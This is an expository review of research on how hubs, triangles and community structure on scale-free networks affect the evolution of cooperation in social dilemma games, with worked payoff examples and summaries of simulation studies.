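# Hubs, Local Clustering and the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks

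## The games, networks and copying rules used in these studies

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which the success of a behaviour depends on how common that behaviour and its rivals are. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) applies it to subjects ranging from contests between hosts and parasites to the spread of ideas among people. Explaining cooperation is one of its standing problems. Helping reduces the helper's own success, and those who take help without giving any do better, so selection should remove the helpers.

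One proposed answer is network reciprocity, the idea that it matters who interacts with whom. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) counts it among the most influential and best quantified answers. Simulations published in 2005 and 2006 found that cooperation does especially well on networks where a few members have very many contacts, and researchers have disagreed about why since then.

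### Payoffs and dilemmas

In the basic game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R, and if both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The ranking of these four numbers determines which game it is.

| Game | Ranking | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|
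| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defecting pays more whatever the partner does |
| Snowdrift game (also called hawk–dove or chicken) | T > R > S > P | Defecting pays more against a cooperator, cooperating pays more against a defector |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Cooperating pays more against a cooperator, but it is a risk, since the partner may defect |

Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco (2012) add a fourth ranking, R > T > S > P, the harmony game, in which cooperating is always the better choice and no dilemma arises. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, set R = 1 and P = 0, so each game can be plotted as a point with coordinates T (from 0 to 2) and S (from −1 to 1).

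Many studies use an even simpler game, the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which R = 1, T = b and S = P = 0, so only the temptation b can vary. An exploited cooperator earns the same as a defector facing another defector, so the game is on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game.

The donation game keeps the sting of exploitation. *Reward from Punishment Does Not Emerge at All Costs* describes cooperation in its terms: an act that costs the actor c and gives the recipient a benefit larger than c. So R is the benefit minus c, T is the whole benefit, S is −c and P is 0. (Papers often write b for this benefit too. It is not the temptation b of the weak game.)

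Suppose now that everyone meets everyone equally often, which theorists call a well-mixed population, and that a share x of the players cooperate. A cooperator earns xR + (1 − x)S per game on average and a defector earns xT + (1 − x)P. The defector's lead is therefore

x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S).

In a prisoner's dilemma both brackets are positive, so defectors earn more than cooperators at every value of x. If players copy whoever earns more, cooperators die out. In the donation game the difference in earnings is c. In the snowdrift game the second bracket is negative, so cooperators increase when they are rare and the population settles at a mixture of the two strategies. In the stag hunt the first bracket is negative instead, and cooperators take over only if there are enough of them at the start. Santos and colleagues reproduced these outcomes in a simulated population of 10,000 in which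 every player met every other.

### Clusters on a lattice

Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that the prisoner's dilemma can have a different outcome when players stay in fixed positions. May describes the model in *Necessity and Chance*. Each square of a large chessboard holds one player, who always cooperates or always defects. Each player plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with the eight surrounding squares and with itself, and its scores are added up. The highest scorer among the occupant and its neighbours then takes over the square. The players have no memory, and only the starting layout is random.

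A cooperator deep inside a block of cooperators scores 9. One on a straight edge of the block scores 6, while a defector just outside that edge touches three cooperators and scores 3b, so the block advances as long as b is below 2. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors surrounded by cooperators touches five cooperators and scores 5b. It wins the next square outwards if 5b is more than 9, which means b must be above 1.8. Between 1.8 and 2, both kinds of block can grow into the other. May reports that the patterns in that range keep shifting endlessly, while the share of cooperators stays around 0.318 from almost any starting point. A rough calculation for perfectly symmetrical patterns gives 12 ln 2 − 8, which is also about 0.318. May did not know why this value also fits the irregular patterns.

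*Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) explains that the cooperators survive because those inside a cluster earn more than the defectors on its border. A cooperator at the edge has a neighbour inside the cluster who earns more than the defector outside, so it keeps cooperating. If players do not play against themselves, the centre of a three-by-three block scores 8 and no defector next to the block scores more than 3b, so the block survives up to b = 8/3. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* cites this bound for all rectangular blocks at least three squares on each side.

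May describes versions with irregularly placed players, with some randomness in who wins a square, and with players who update at different times. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted in these versions over a broad range of b values.

Every player on this board has the same number of neighbours, except those on the edge squares. There are no hubs, and cooperators are protected only by being next to each other.

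### Describing a network

In a network, individuals can have different numbers of neighbours. For example, in a group of seven people, Hal knows Ann, Bea, Cal, Dan and Eve. Ann and Bea also know each other, and Eve knows Fay. Each person is a node, and a link joins each pair who know each other.

A node's degree is the number of its neighbours. Hal has degree 5; Ann, Bea and Eve have 2; Cal, Dan and Fay have 1. The average is 2, so Hal is the hub, a node whose degree is far above the average (studies differ on how far above it must be). Degree heterogeneity is the inequality among these degrees. One common measure is their variance, which is about 1.7 here. If seven people formed a ring and each knew only the two beside them, the average degree would also be 2, but the variance would be zero.

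A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other, forming a triangle with the node. Ann's neighbours are Hal and Bea, who know each other, so Ann scores 1. Bea also scores 1. Hal has ten pairs of neighbours, and only Ann and Bea know each other, so he scores 0.1. Eve scores 0, and people with a single neighbour count as 0 by convention. The average over all seven people is 0.3.

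Assortativity is the tendency of nodes to link to nodes of similar degree. The usual measure is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of a link, which runs from −1 to 1. Hal's links all go to people with few acquaintances, and his network is strongly disassortative, with a correlation of about −0.59. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) compares the effects of average degree, variance in degree, clustering and assortativity.

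In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree k falls roughly as k to the power of minus gamma, with gamma usually between 2 and 3. If gamma is 3, nodes with twice the degree are eight times rarer. A bell curve falls off far faster. With gamma at 3, the largest degree grows roughly as the square root of the number of nodes, so in a network of 10,000 nodes with an average degree of 4, the biggest hub has on the order of a hundred links or more. Hubs are larger when gamma is lower.

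### Building one

The standard method for building a scale-free network comes from Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, who published it in 1999. It starts with a handful of nodes. Each step adds a new node and links it to m different existing nodes, each chosen with a probability proportional to its current degree. Nodes with more links therefore tend to gain new ones faster, which produces a scale-free network with gamma equal to 3 and an average degree of about 2m. The oldest nodes end up with the most links and, as Santos and colleagues point out, tend to be linked to one another. The method does not produce the small, tightly knit communities found in many real networks.

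In the configuration model, the researcher first decides the degree of every node and gives each node that many loose link-ends, or stubs. A computer then joins randomly chosen pairs of stubs, producing a network that has the prescribed degrees but is otherwise random. Repeatedly picking two links in an existing network and swapping their ends gives much the same result, because it changes who is linked to whom without changing any node's degree. Santos and colleagues did this to Barabási–Albert networks, which gave them pairs of networks with identical degrees and different wiring.

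Researchers disagree about how common scale-free networks are in nature. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 data sets and found the strongest grade of evidence for a power law in 4% of them and neither direct nor indirect evidence in 49%. They judged social networks at best weakly scale-free. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) counters that many networks qualify once one allows for their limited size. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, attributes much of the disagreement to definitions, since some researchers use "scale-free" for an ideal that a network approaches as it grows without limit, while others apply it to the finite networks they can measure.

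### One generation of a simulation

Santos and colleagues used a procedure that many later studies copied or adapted. They placed 10,000 players on a network with an average degree of 4, made a random half of them cooperators, and repeated the following steps.

1. Every pair of linked players plays the game once. A player uses the same strategy against all neighbours.
2. Each player adds up the payoffs from all its games.
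3. Each player x picks one neighbour y at random. If y earned more, x copies y's strategy with probability (Py − Px)/[k(T − S)], where Px and Py are the two totals and k is the larger of the two players' degrees.
4. All players who are going to switch do so at the same moment, and the next generation begins.

Each simulation ran for 10,000 generations before the share of cooperators was averaged over another 1,000. Each setting had 100 simulations, ten on each of ten networks. Letting players update at different moments made no qualitative difference to the results.

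Step 3 is proportional imitation. The divisor k(T − S) keeps the probability from exceeding 1, because two players' totals in a prisoner's dilemma can never differ by more than that. For the other games, a slightly more general expression replaces T − S. Szabó and Fáth show in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that in a large well-mixed population this rule reproduces the replicator equation, the standard equation of the field, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its lead over the average payoff. Any different result on a network must therefore be due to the network.

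Suppose the seven acquaintances from the earlier example play the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5. Hal, Ann and Bea cooperate and the rest defect. Hal earns 2 in total, 1 each from Ann and Bea and nothing from the other three neighbors. Cal plays only Hal and earns 1.5 by defecting. Hal is therefore the only neighbor Cal can copy, and because Hal earned 0.5 more, Cal switches to cooperation with probability 0.5/(5 × 1.5), or about 7%. Hal has no reason to copy Cal, who earned less.

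This comparison used accumulated payoffs, each player's total over all games. Some studies instead use averaged payoffs, which divide that total by the player's degree. On the same network and in the same game, Hal's averaged payoff is 0.4 and Cal's is 1.5, so Hal may now copy Cal rather than the reverse.

The other common copying rule is the Fermi rule, named after a function from statistical physics. Player x again picks a neighbour y at random, and copies it with probability

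1/(1 + exp[−(Py − Px)/K]).

K stands for noise or uncertainty. When payoffs are equal, the probability of copying is one half. As K approaches zero, the player copies anyone who did better and nobody who did worse, and when K is very large, the choice is close to a coin toss. With K = 0.1 and total payoffs, Cal would copy Hal with a probability of more than 99%, compared with 7% under proportional imitation. Unlike proportional imitation, the Fermi rule also lets a player copy someone who earned less, so Hal would copy Cal in a little under 1% of their comparisons.

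Mathematicians tend to prefer death–birth updating. A player chosen at random dies, and a neighbour's strategy fills the empty place, with each neighbour's chance proportional to its payoff. If Cal dies, Hal is the only neighbour, so a cooperator is certain to take the place. If Hal dies, two cooperators with payoffs of 2 each compete against three defectors with payoffs of 1.5 each, so the chance that a cooperator takes the place is 4 in 8.5, or 47%. Exact results usually require weak selection, the limit in which payoffs shift these chances only slightly. For the donation game, it is then possible to calculate each network's critical benefit-to-cost ratio, above which selection favours cooperation.

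### Three claims to keep apart

The finding that cooperation thrives on scale-free networks can support quite different conclusions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that, of two networks with the same average degree, the one with the greater spread of degrees will end up with more cooperators. Santos and colleagues assert this for the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. Testing it means varying the degrees while holding as much else as possible fixed, which is difficult because changing the degrees usually changes the wiring too.

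A stronger claim is that cooperating hubs cause the rise in cooperation. On this account, cooperators take over the hubs and earn high payoffs there, and their many neighbors copy them. Unequal degrees could raise cooperation for another reason, so comparing whole networks cannot show whether the claim is true. A researcher has to intervene on the hubs, for instance by forcing them to defect, and see whether cooperation falls.

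Another claim is that local structure, meaning triangles, communities, or groups of nodes that are similar in some underlying respect, does more for cooperation than hubs do. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2018) proposes a mechanism of this kind, in which cooperators on a scale-free network gather in clusters within a hidden space of similarity and shield one another, much as they do on Nowak and May's board. The natural test is to rewire the links while keeping every node's degree. Whether local structure appears to matter more than hubs, however, depends on how far a study varies each of them. A network with mild inequality in degree and many triangles will make local structure look important, while the opposite choice will make hubs look important.

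## The case that hubs drive cooperation

In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco published the simulations that started this line of research. They placed 10,000 players on Barabási–Albert networks with an average degree of 4 and had them play either the weak prisoner's dilemma or the snowdrift game, with accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation. They averaged each data point over 100 runs. More than 80% of players ended up cooperating in both games, except when the temptation to defect was high. On rings where every player had the same number of neighbours, cooperation collapsed as the temptation rose.

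The snowdrift result was the more surprising of the two, because Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli had reported a year earlier that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in that game.

Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators survived on the rings only if each player had between 4 and about 64 neighbours, and that the range of b they could tolerate narrowed as that number grew. Their review also plots the scale-free results beside those for two lattices, with the noise on each lattice set to the level that suits cooperators best. Cooperators still do far better on the scale-free networks, and they do better on a scale-free network rich in triangles than on a Barabási–Albert network.

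Other researchers have reproduced the basic finding under the same rule, though high levels of cooperation occur mainly on sparse networks. Li, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*, let their populations settle for 50,000 generations instead of 10,000, and cooperators still dominated on Barabási–Albert networks with an average degree of 4. With an average degree of 8, however, only about 40% of the players cooperated at b = 2. The original work had reported that more links per player help cooperators on these networks. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) reports the opposite for accumulated payoffs, and explains that clusters form more easily when players have few neighbours because a cooperator then meets fewer defectors.

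### What extra links are worth

On a ring, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster and the defector beside it play the same number of games. If they also have the same number of cooperating neighbours, the defector earns more. Santos and colleagues use a short calculation to show how unequal degrees change this.

Take a cooperator with N₁ neighbours and a defector with N₂, and suppose that each of them has D defecting neighbours. With R = 1 and P = 0, the cooperator's total is

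(N₁ − D) + S·D,

and the defector's total is

(N₂ − D)·T.

If N₁ and N₂ are equal, the defector earns more in every prisoner's dilemma, because T is above 1 and S is below 0 (or equal to 0 in the weak version). If they differ, the number of links can outweigh the defector's advantage in a single game. For example, in the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5, a cooperator with 20 neighbours earns 18 and a defector with four neighbours earns 3 if each has two defecting neighbours.

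This does not yet favour cooperation. If the two players swap positions, the defector earns 27 and the cooperator earns 2. A high degree multiplies the earnings of whoever has it, and at a random start it multiplies a defector's earnings by more. The case for hubs must therefore explain why cooperators would keep the high-degree positions and defectors would lose them.

### Why a defecting hub starves

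Santos, João Rodrigues and Pacheco explained in 2006 why hubs favour cooperation. A hub gets a higher payoff than most of its neighbours, so they tend to copy it. Neighbours that copy a defecting hub stop providing it with any benefit, and its payoff falls, whereas each neighbour that starts copying a cooperating hub raises that hub's payoff. Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, describe this as negative feedback on defecting hubs and positive feedback on cooperating ones. When a defecting hub is connected to a cooperating hub, its payoff eventually falls below the cooperating hub's, and it switches to cooperation.

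A small example shows how fast each part of this happens. Two linked hubs each have ten leaves, players whose only neighbour is that hub. One hub cooperates and the other defects. Half of each hub's leaves cooperate, and b is 1.5.

The cooperating hub earns 1 from each of its five cooperating leaves, for a total of 5. The defecting hub earns 1.5 from each of its five cooperating leaves and from the cooperating hub, for a total of 9. Each hub has 11 links, so under proportional imitation the divisor is 11 × 1.5, or 16.5.

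The leaves change strategy first, and each can copy only its hub. A cooperating leaf of the defecting hub earns nothing, so it switches with probability 9/16.5, about 55% per generation. A defecting leaf of the cooperating hub earns 1.5 and switches with probability (5 − 1.5)/16.5, about 21%. The hubs change more slowly because each picks the other for comparison only once in 11 generations on average.

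| | At the start | After the leaves have copied their hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating hub's total | 5 | 10 |
| Defecting hub's total | 9 | 1.5 |
| Which hub may copy the other | The cooperator | The defector |
| Probability of copying, once it has picked the other hub | 24% | 52% |
| Probability per generation | 2.2% | 4.7% |

The cooperating hub is likely to switch to defection only in the first few generations, if at all. After one generation the defecting hub has lost more than half of its cooperating leaves on average and earns about 4.9, while the cooperating hub earns about 6.1. Summed over the first few generations, the chance that the cooperating hub switches before it out-earns the defecting hub is roughly 2.4%. If it does switch, both hubs defect and every leaf then defects too. Otherwise the defecting hub switches to cooperation after about 20 generations on average.

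Li and colleagues consider a harsher start, in which one hub defects and everyone else cooperates. With 50 links per hub and b = 1.5, the cooperating hub would copy the defecting hub about a third of the time if it compared itself with that hub. But it makes that comparison only once in 50 generations on average, and all the defecting hub's leaves switch to defection in the first generation, which cuts that hub's payoff to 1.5. The cooperating hub therefore has about a 0.7% chance of switching to defection. Larger hubs are safer because they compare themselves with each other less often, and their leaves change sides in the meantime.

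A hub in a full-sized network is more exposed than this. It may have links to several other hubs, about half of which defect when starting strategies are random, and any of these defectors could convert it before it converts them. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) examines small graphs built from stars and finds cases where a defecting hub takes over a neighbouring cooperating hub, after which defection is likely to spread through the population.

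The explanation also doesn't show that the second hub will keep cooperating or that its leaves will follow. Suppose all ten of its leaves have become defectors by the time it starts to cooperate. The hub earns 1, from the other hub, while each leaf earns 1.5 by exploiting it. The leaves don't copy the hub because they earn more than it does, but the hub may copy one of them and go back to defecting. In the isolated pair of stars, this hub switches back and forth indefinitely and its leaves never cooperate.

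A single cooperating leaf would be enough to start the spread of cooperation, since the hub would then earn 2. The published simulations of paired hubs let such leaves appear. Li and colleagues had leaves copy one another at random with probability 0.1, to stand in for the rest of the network. Over 1,000 runs at b = 1.5, cooperation on the defecting hub's star fell almost to zero, the cooperating hub converted the defecting one, and cooperators then eliminated the defectors. Szabó and Fáth show much the same sequence for hubs with 49 leaves each, starting from a mix of cooperators and defectors. By their account, both hubs need many neighbours and the random copying must not be too strong, but the hubs can differ slightly in size.

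That stand-in is reasonable for the networks studied in 2005. With an average degree of 4, each new node in a Barabási–Albert network brings two links, so even the least connected players have a second neighbour through whom cooperation can reach them. It does mean that hubs alone cannot complete the spread of cooperation. The account also depends on links between hubs, so that a hub with a low payoff can copy one with a high payoff, and on some cooperators surviving around a hub that has just switched strategy.

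### Who holds the hubs

If the account is right, cooperators should hold the best-connected positions. Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco grouped players by degree in networks of 1,000 players at b = 1.7 and found that cooperators were most common in the highest-degree groups. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* reports that at an average degree of 8 and b above 1.8, cooperators may fail to take the hubs, and the network then no longer promotes cooperation.

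So cooperation flourishes where, and only where, cooperators occupy the hubs. That fits the claim that hubs drive cooperation well, but it would also be true if hubs merely followed their neighbours. A cooperating hub whose neighbours mostly cooperate earns more than almost any of them, so it keeps cooperating, whatever made those neighbours cooperate. Counting strategies at the end of a run cannot distinguish the two explanations. Observing whether hubs or their neighbours change first would help a little, though a hub that changes early may still not be necessary to the result.

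Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco also limited how many links a player could have. Cooperation persisted under a moderate limit but collapsed when the limit was low enough. This is stronger evidence than the occupancy counts because the researchers changed the network instead of only observing it. It also shows that cooperation doesn't require the full tail of very large degrees, which makes the result more relevant to people, who can maintain only a limited number of relationships.

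Some collapse was bound to happen, though. If the average degree is 4 and no node may have more than 4 links, every node has exactly 4, and the network is as uniform as the ring. A cap removes the hubs, but it also evens out degrees across the whole population and breaks up the dense set of links among the oldest nodes. The collapse supports the weak claim that unequal degrees raise cooperation, but it provides little evidence about whether the hubs themselves have to cooperate.

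Of the early studies Szabó and Fáth describe, the closest to an intervention on hubs is a 2002 paper by Kim and colleagues, which used a different model. They gave one player unusual influence over others, and when they switched that player from cooperation to defection, cooperation dropped sharply. Because they built this influence into the model, the result shows how much damage an influential defector can do, but not whether having many links is enough to give a player such influence.

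### Beyond the weak prisoner's dilemma

The simulations described so far mostly use a game in which an exploited cooperator loses nothing. In 2006, Santos and colleagues covered the whole plane of T and S values on three kinds of network: networks with only mild differences in degree, Barabási–Albert networks, and Barabási–Albert networks rewired without changing any node's degree.

Even mild differences in degree raised cooperation in all three dilemmas compared with a population in which everyone meets everyone. Cooperators survived in part of the prisoner's dilemma region, where they would otherwise have vanished. In the snowdrift region, defectors outnumbered cooperators only at a higher temptation to defect.

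On Barabási–Albert networks the effects were much larger. Defectors disappeared from the entire snowdrift region. In the stag hunt, a well-mixed population that starts with half cooperators ends in cooperation only if S is greater than T − 1, but on the scale-free networks cooperators survived even when S was well below that value. In the prisoner's dilemma they survived in large numbers, but only down to a certain value of S. The results were the same for populations up to 100,000, but with around 100 players, chance had too much influence for a clear outcome.

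Across these maps, lowering the sucker's payoff, S, harms cooperation more than raising the temptation, T. In the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks, the border between survival and extinction of cooperators is nearly flat, so raising T has little effect, while lowering S soon drives cooperators extinct. Santos and colleagues call a negative S the major threat to cooperation. They argue that long-range links break up compact groups of cooperators, which harms cooperation when exploited players lose a lot, but that unequal degrees favor cooperation and usually outweigh this effect.

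The two linked hubs show why S matters more than b in this example. At the start, the cooperating hub has six defecting neighbours, five leaves and the other hub. If b rises from 1.5 to 2, the hub still earns 5 and each of its defecting leaves earns 2, so the leaves still copy the hub. If b stays at 1.5 but S falls to −1, the hub loses 1 to each of its six defecting neighbours and its total drops to −1, while each defecting leaf earns 1.5. The hub then copies the leaves, and the feedback never starts. With b at 1.5, the turning point for this pair of hubs is at an S of about −0.58.

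A leaf can collect the temptation payoff only once, from its hub, but the hub receives the sucker's payoff from every defector around it. In the donation game, the same hub receives five benefits and incurs eleven costs, while a defecting leaf receives one benefit and incurs no cost. The hub earns more than a defecting leaf only if the benefit is more than 2.75 times the cost. A random start that gave the hub fewer cooperating leaves would raise that threshold. The most striking results for hubs therefore come from the version of the prisoner's dilemma most favorable to them, and the 80% figure cannot be assumed to hold in games where helping is costly.

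Santos, Marta Santos and Pacheco extended the idea to public goods games in 2008. In these games, group members can pay into a common pot, and everyone shares the enlarged sum equally, including those who paid nothing. Each player hosts one game with its neighbours and joins the games that they host, so a hub with 20 neighbours plays 21 games. According to Peña and Rochat, unequal degrees helped cooperation moderately when cooperators paid a fixed cost per game, and a great deal when they split one fixed cost over all their games, so that a cooperating hub paid no more than a leaf. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) argues that diversity of this kind turns a dilemma in which defection always wins into a coordination problem, where cooperators can take over once there are enough of them, or even into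 a game that cooperators dominate.

Peña and Rochat found that this result depends on who copies whom. In the 2008 model, players share games with their neighbours' neighbours but copy only their direct neighbours. When players could copy anyone they shared a game with, the advantage of Barabási–Albert networks almost disappeared. Two leaves of the same hub can then copy each other, and a defecting leaf often does better than a cooperating one, so the hub no longer determines whether its leaves cooperate.

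The same simulations also offer some support for the view that hubs drive cooperation. When the number of games per player was very unequal, most runs ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, so an intermediate average level of cooperation mostly reflected how often each outcome occurred. In these runs, the strategy that most hubs played spread to the whole population.

### Cores of permanent cooperators

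The average share of cooperators can stay steady while many individual players switch strategies. In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues (2007) tracked individual players to see which ones cooperated. They used the weak prisoner's dilemma with proportional imitation on Barabási–Albert networks and on random networks, where degrees vary only mildly. All the networks had 4,000 nodes and an average degree of 4. They let each population settle for at least 5,000 generations, then recorded it for another 10,000. They repeated this for at least 1,000 combinations of network and starting layout.

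Three kinds of player emerged. Pure cooperators cooperated in every recorded generation, pure defectors never did, and fluctuating players switched between the two. Fluctuating players were the largest group over a wide range of the temptation b. On scale-free networks, the average level of cooperation was higher than the share of pure cooperators at every value of b, so some of the cooperation always came from fluctuating players.

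As the temptation to defect, b, rose, the share of pure cooperators on random networks dropped abruptly, until nearly everyone was switching between cooperating and defecting. At still higher b, pure defectors appeared and the share of these fluctuating individuals fell suddenly, while the share of pure cooperators hardly changed. On scale-free networks, the share of pure cooperators declined smoothly. Random networks had more pure cooperators at low b, but scale-free networks had more from a moderate value of b onwards.

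On scale-free networks, the pure cooperators always formed a single connected group, or cooperator core, that contained the hubs. On random networks they usually split into several cores. Pure defectors formed scattered groups on scale-free networks and, at high temptations, one large group on random networks. A single core has a smaller boundary than several small ones, and a much smaller share of the pure cooperators on scale-free networks had a link to a fluctuating player. As the temptation b increased, the core lost its outer members first and its hubs last.

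This is the best early evidence for the hub account because it shows that hubs cooperate throughout, not just when someone counts the cooperators. It also shows what the rest of the population does around them. But hubs are only part of the explanation that Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues give for the stability of a core.

A cooperator with c cooperating neighbours earns c, and a defector with d cooperating neighbours earns b times d. The cooperator is safe from that defector as long as d is no greater than c/b, and the core is stable if this holds for every member and each of its defecting neighbours. At b = 1.5, a hub with 60 cooperating neighbours is safe from any defector with 40 or fewer, but a player with only two is at risk from a defector that also has two. Such players need more links to other members of the core. Adding links within a group that is already connected creates cycles,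 which are closed paths from a player back to itself, and the shortest of these is a triangle.

Scale-free networks have many more short cycles than random ones. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues cite estimates that the number of cycles of length L grows like (log N)^L in scale-free networks and like (⟨k⟩ − 1)^L in random ones, where N is the number of nodes and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree. Leaving out constant factors, a network of 4,000 nodes with average degree 4 would have about 570 triangles if it were scale-free and 27 if it were random. On this account, the hubs connect groups of cycles that would otherwise be separate.

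This account puts hubs at the centre of the core, but it also depends on how the hubs' neighbours connect to one another, because cycles are local structure. Hubs also produce many of the cycles, since two linked players are more likely to share a neighbour if some players have links to a large part of the network. The random networks in this comparison lacked both the hubs and most of the short cycles, and either difference could explain why they had no single core.

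## The case for triangles and communities

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues attributed the stability of cooperator cores partly to short closed loops of links. A rival view is that these loops matter most. On this view, cooperators survive where their neighbours are also linked to one another, and a network can have such neighbourhoods with or without hubs.

### What a triangle pays

Suppose everyone in a network has four neighbours, nearly everyone defects, and they play the weak prisoner's dilemma. Three cooperators who are all linked to each other earn 2 each. A defector linked to one of them earns b, which is less than 2 over the usual range, so the cooperator has no reason to copy it. If the three cooperators are in a line instead, the middle one still earns 2, but the two at the ends earn only 1, less than any defector beside them, who earns at least b. Once one end player defects, the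 remaining two earn 1 each, and both earn less than the defectors beside them.

Closing the line into a triangle takes one more link and raises the lowest payoff in the group from 1 to 2. It also reduces the group's links to outsiders from eight to six, which leaves fewer openings for defectors.

The same arithmetic can favour a defector. A defector outside the triangle that is linked to two of its members earns 2b, which is more than any of the three members earns whenever b > 1. This defector also forms a triangle with the two cooperators it exploits, so a triangle protects cooperators when all three of its members cooperate but raises a defector's payoff when only two do.

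Triangles that share corners but not sides reduce this danger, because each outsider then knows only one member of the group. Suppose every player belongs to two such triangles, and Mia, one of the three cooperators, shares her second triangle with two defectors, Ned and Oz. She earns 2 and they each earn b. If Ned copies her, Mia earns 3, Ned earns 1 and Oz earns 2b. If b is below 1.5, Oz now earns less than Mia and may copy her, which completes a second triangle of cooperators. Ned may switch back first, but then the process can start again. If b is above 1.5, Oz earns more than Mia, and she may copy him.

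Simulations on networks without hubs also show that this arrangement favours cooperators when noise is low, meaning that players rarely copy someone who earned less. *Phase diagrams for Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* compares lattices on which everyone has four neighbours. Where overlapping triangles span the whole lattice, cooperation is highest at the lowest noise. On the other lattices, cooperators die out as the noise approaches zero. In *Cooperation in noisy case*, Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki used two random networks of degree 4, one of them built from triangles joined at their corners. According to Gianetto and Heydari's summary in *Sparse cliques trump scale-free networks in coordination and competition* (2016), triangles helped cooperation at low noise but limited it at high noise.

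### Adding triangles to scale-free networks

Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco made an early comparison on networks with hubs. They used the Barabási–Albert network and the "minimal model", in which each new node picks an existing link at random and attaches to both of its ends. A node with more links is more likely to be at an end of the chosen link, so it still gains new links faster, and the degrees follow the same power law with gamma equal to 3. But every new node completes a triangle, so the clustering coefficient was near 0.7, compared with about 0.001 for the Barabási–Albert network.

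Cooperators did well on both the Barabási–Albert network, which had almost no triangles, and the minimal model, which had them, but did better on the minimal model. Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco concluded that cooperation does not need triangles, and the Barabási–Albert result is enough to support that, since most players cooperated there. Triangles could still help, which would fit the higher cooperation on the minimal model. Because both networks had hubs, the comparison cannot show whether triangles would have sustained cooperation without hubs. The networks were also grown in different ways and may differ in more than their triangles.

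The average clustering coefficient of 0.7 is also easy to misread, because it mostly describes the surroundings of players with few links. In the minimal model, a node with k links belongs to k − 1 triangles, so its clustering coefficient is 2/k. Half of the players have only two neighbours, who are always linked to each other, so these players have a coefficient of 1. A hub with 100 links has a coefficient of 0.02.

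Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, varied the clustering in steps, using a model by Petter Holme and Beom Jun Kim that extends the Barabási–Albert method. In their version, each new node brings three links. The first goes to an existing node chosen with probability proportional to its degree. Each of the other two goes to a random neighbour of that node with probability p, which closes a triangle. Otherwise, it goes to another node chosen by degree. Setting p to zero gives the Barabási–Albert network, and raising p adds triangles while gamma stays at 3.

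Each network had 5,000 players and a clustering coefficient of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.33, 0.46 or 0.65. The players faced the weak prisoner's dilemma with accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation, and the temptation b ranged from 1 to values at which everyone defected. Assenza and colleagues discarded the first 5,000 generations, waited until the number of cooperators had settled, and averaged 1,000 runs for each setting, each on a new network.

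At the highest clustering, nearly everyone cooperated up to b = 2, whereas without clustering, cooperation declined steadily as b rose from 1. Between b = 2 and b = 2.5, cooperation on the highly clustered networks collapsed from a high level to zero. On networks with few triangles, it approached zero more gradually, and a few cooperators survived at higher values of b. Clustering therefore helped cooperators when they were a large majority but made small minorities less likely to survive.

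The collapse occurs outside the range that most studies consider. When b is above 2, a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators do, and many definitions of the prisoner's dilemma exclude that case. When b is between 1 and 2, these simulations show only a benefit from triangles.

Assenza and colleagues attribute the benefit of clustering to players with few links. On a Barabási–Albert network, some of these players are linked only to hubs and copy them. On a clustered network, they are usually linked to a hub and to another sparsely linked neighbour of that hub, and these two neighbours can earn payoffs from each other.

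For example, suppose a hub and its ten leaves all cooperate at b = 1.5, and the hub then switches to defection and earns 15. If the leaves have no other neighbours, each earns nothing and copies the hub with probability 15/15, so all ten defect in the next generation. If the leaves are linked in pairs, each earns 1 from its partner and compares itself with the hub only half the time, so it switches with probability ½ × 14/15, or about 47%. The links between leaves also slow copying when the hub cooperates and the leaves defect, but two defecting leaves earn nothing from each other.

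This mechanism needs hubs as well as triangles. On both clustered and unclustered networks, the players with the most links were the most likely to cooperate, and those with intermediate degrees were the least likely. The two kinds of network differed as cooperation broke down. Assenza and colleagues compared them at the same overall level of cooperation, first 35% and then 5%. With no clustering, nearly all players above a certain degree still cooperated and few below it did, so defection had spread upward from the less connected players. With a clustering coefficient of 0.65, defection had spread among players of every degree, including the hubs.

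Triangles give hubs a more direct benefit in public goods games. *Feedback reciprocity mechanism promotes the cooperation of highly clustered scale-free networks* (Rong, Yang and Wang, 2010) used Holme–Kim networks of 5,000 players with an average degree of 6. Each cooperator split a fixed contribution of 1 across all its games. Under the Fermi rule, cooperation survived with a smaller multiplier on the common pot when clustering was higher.

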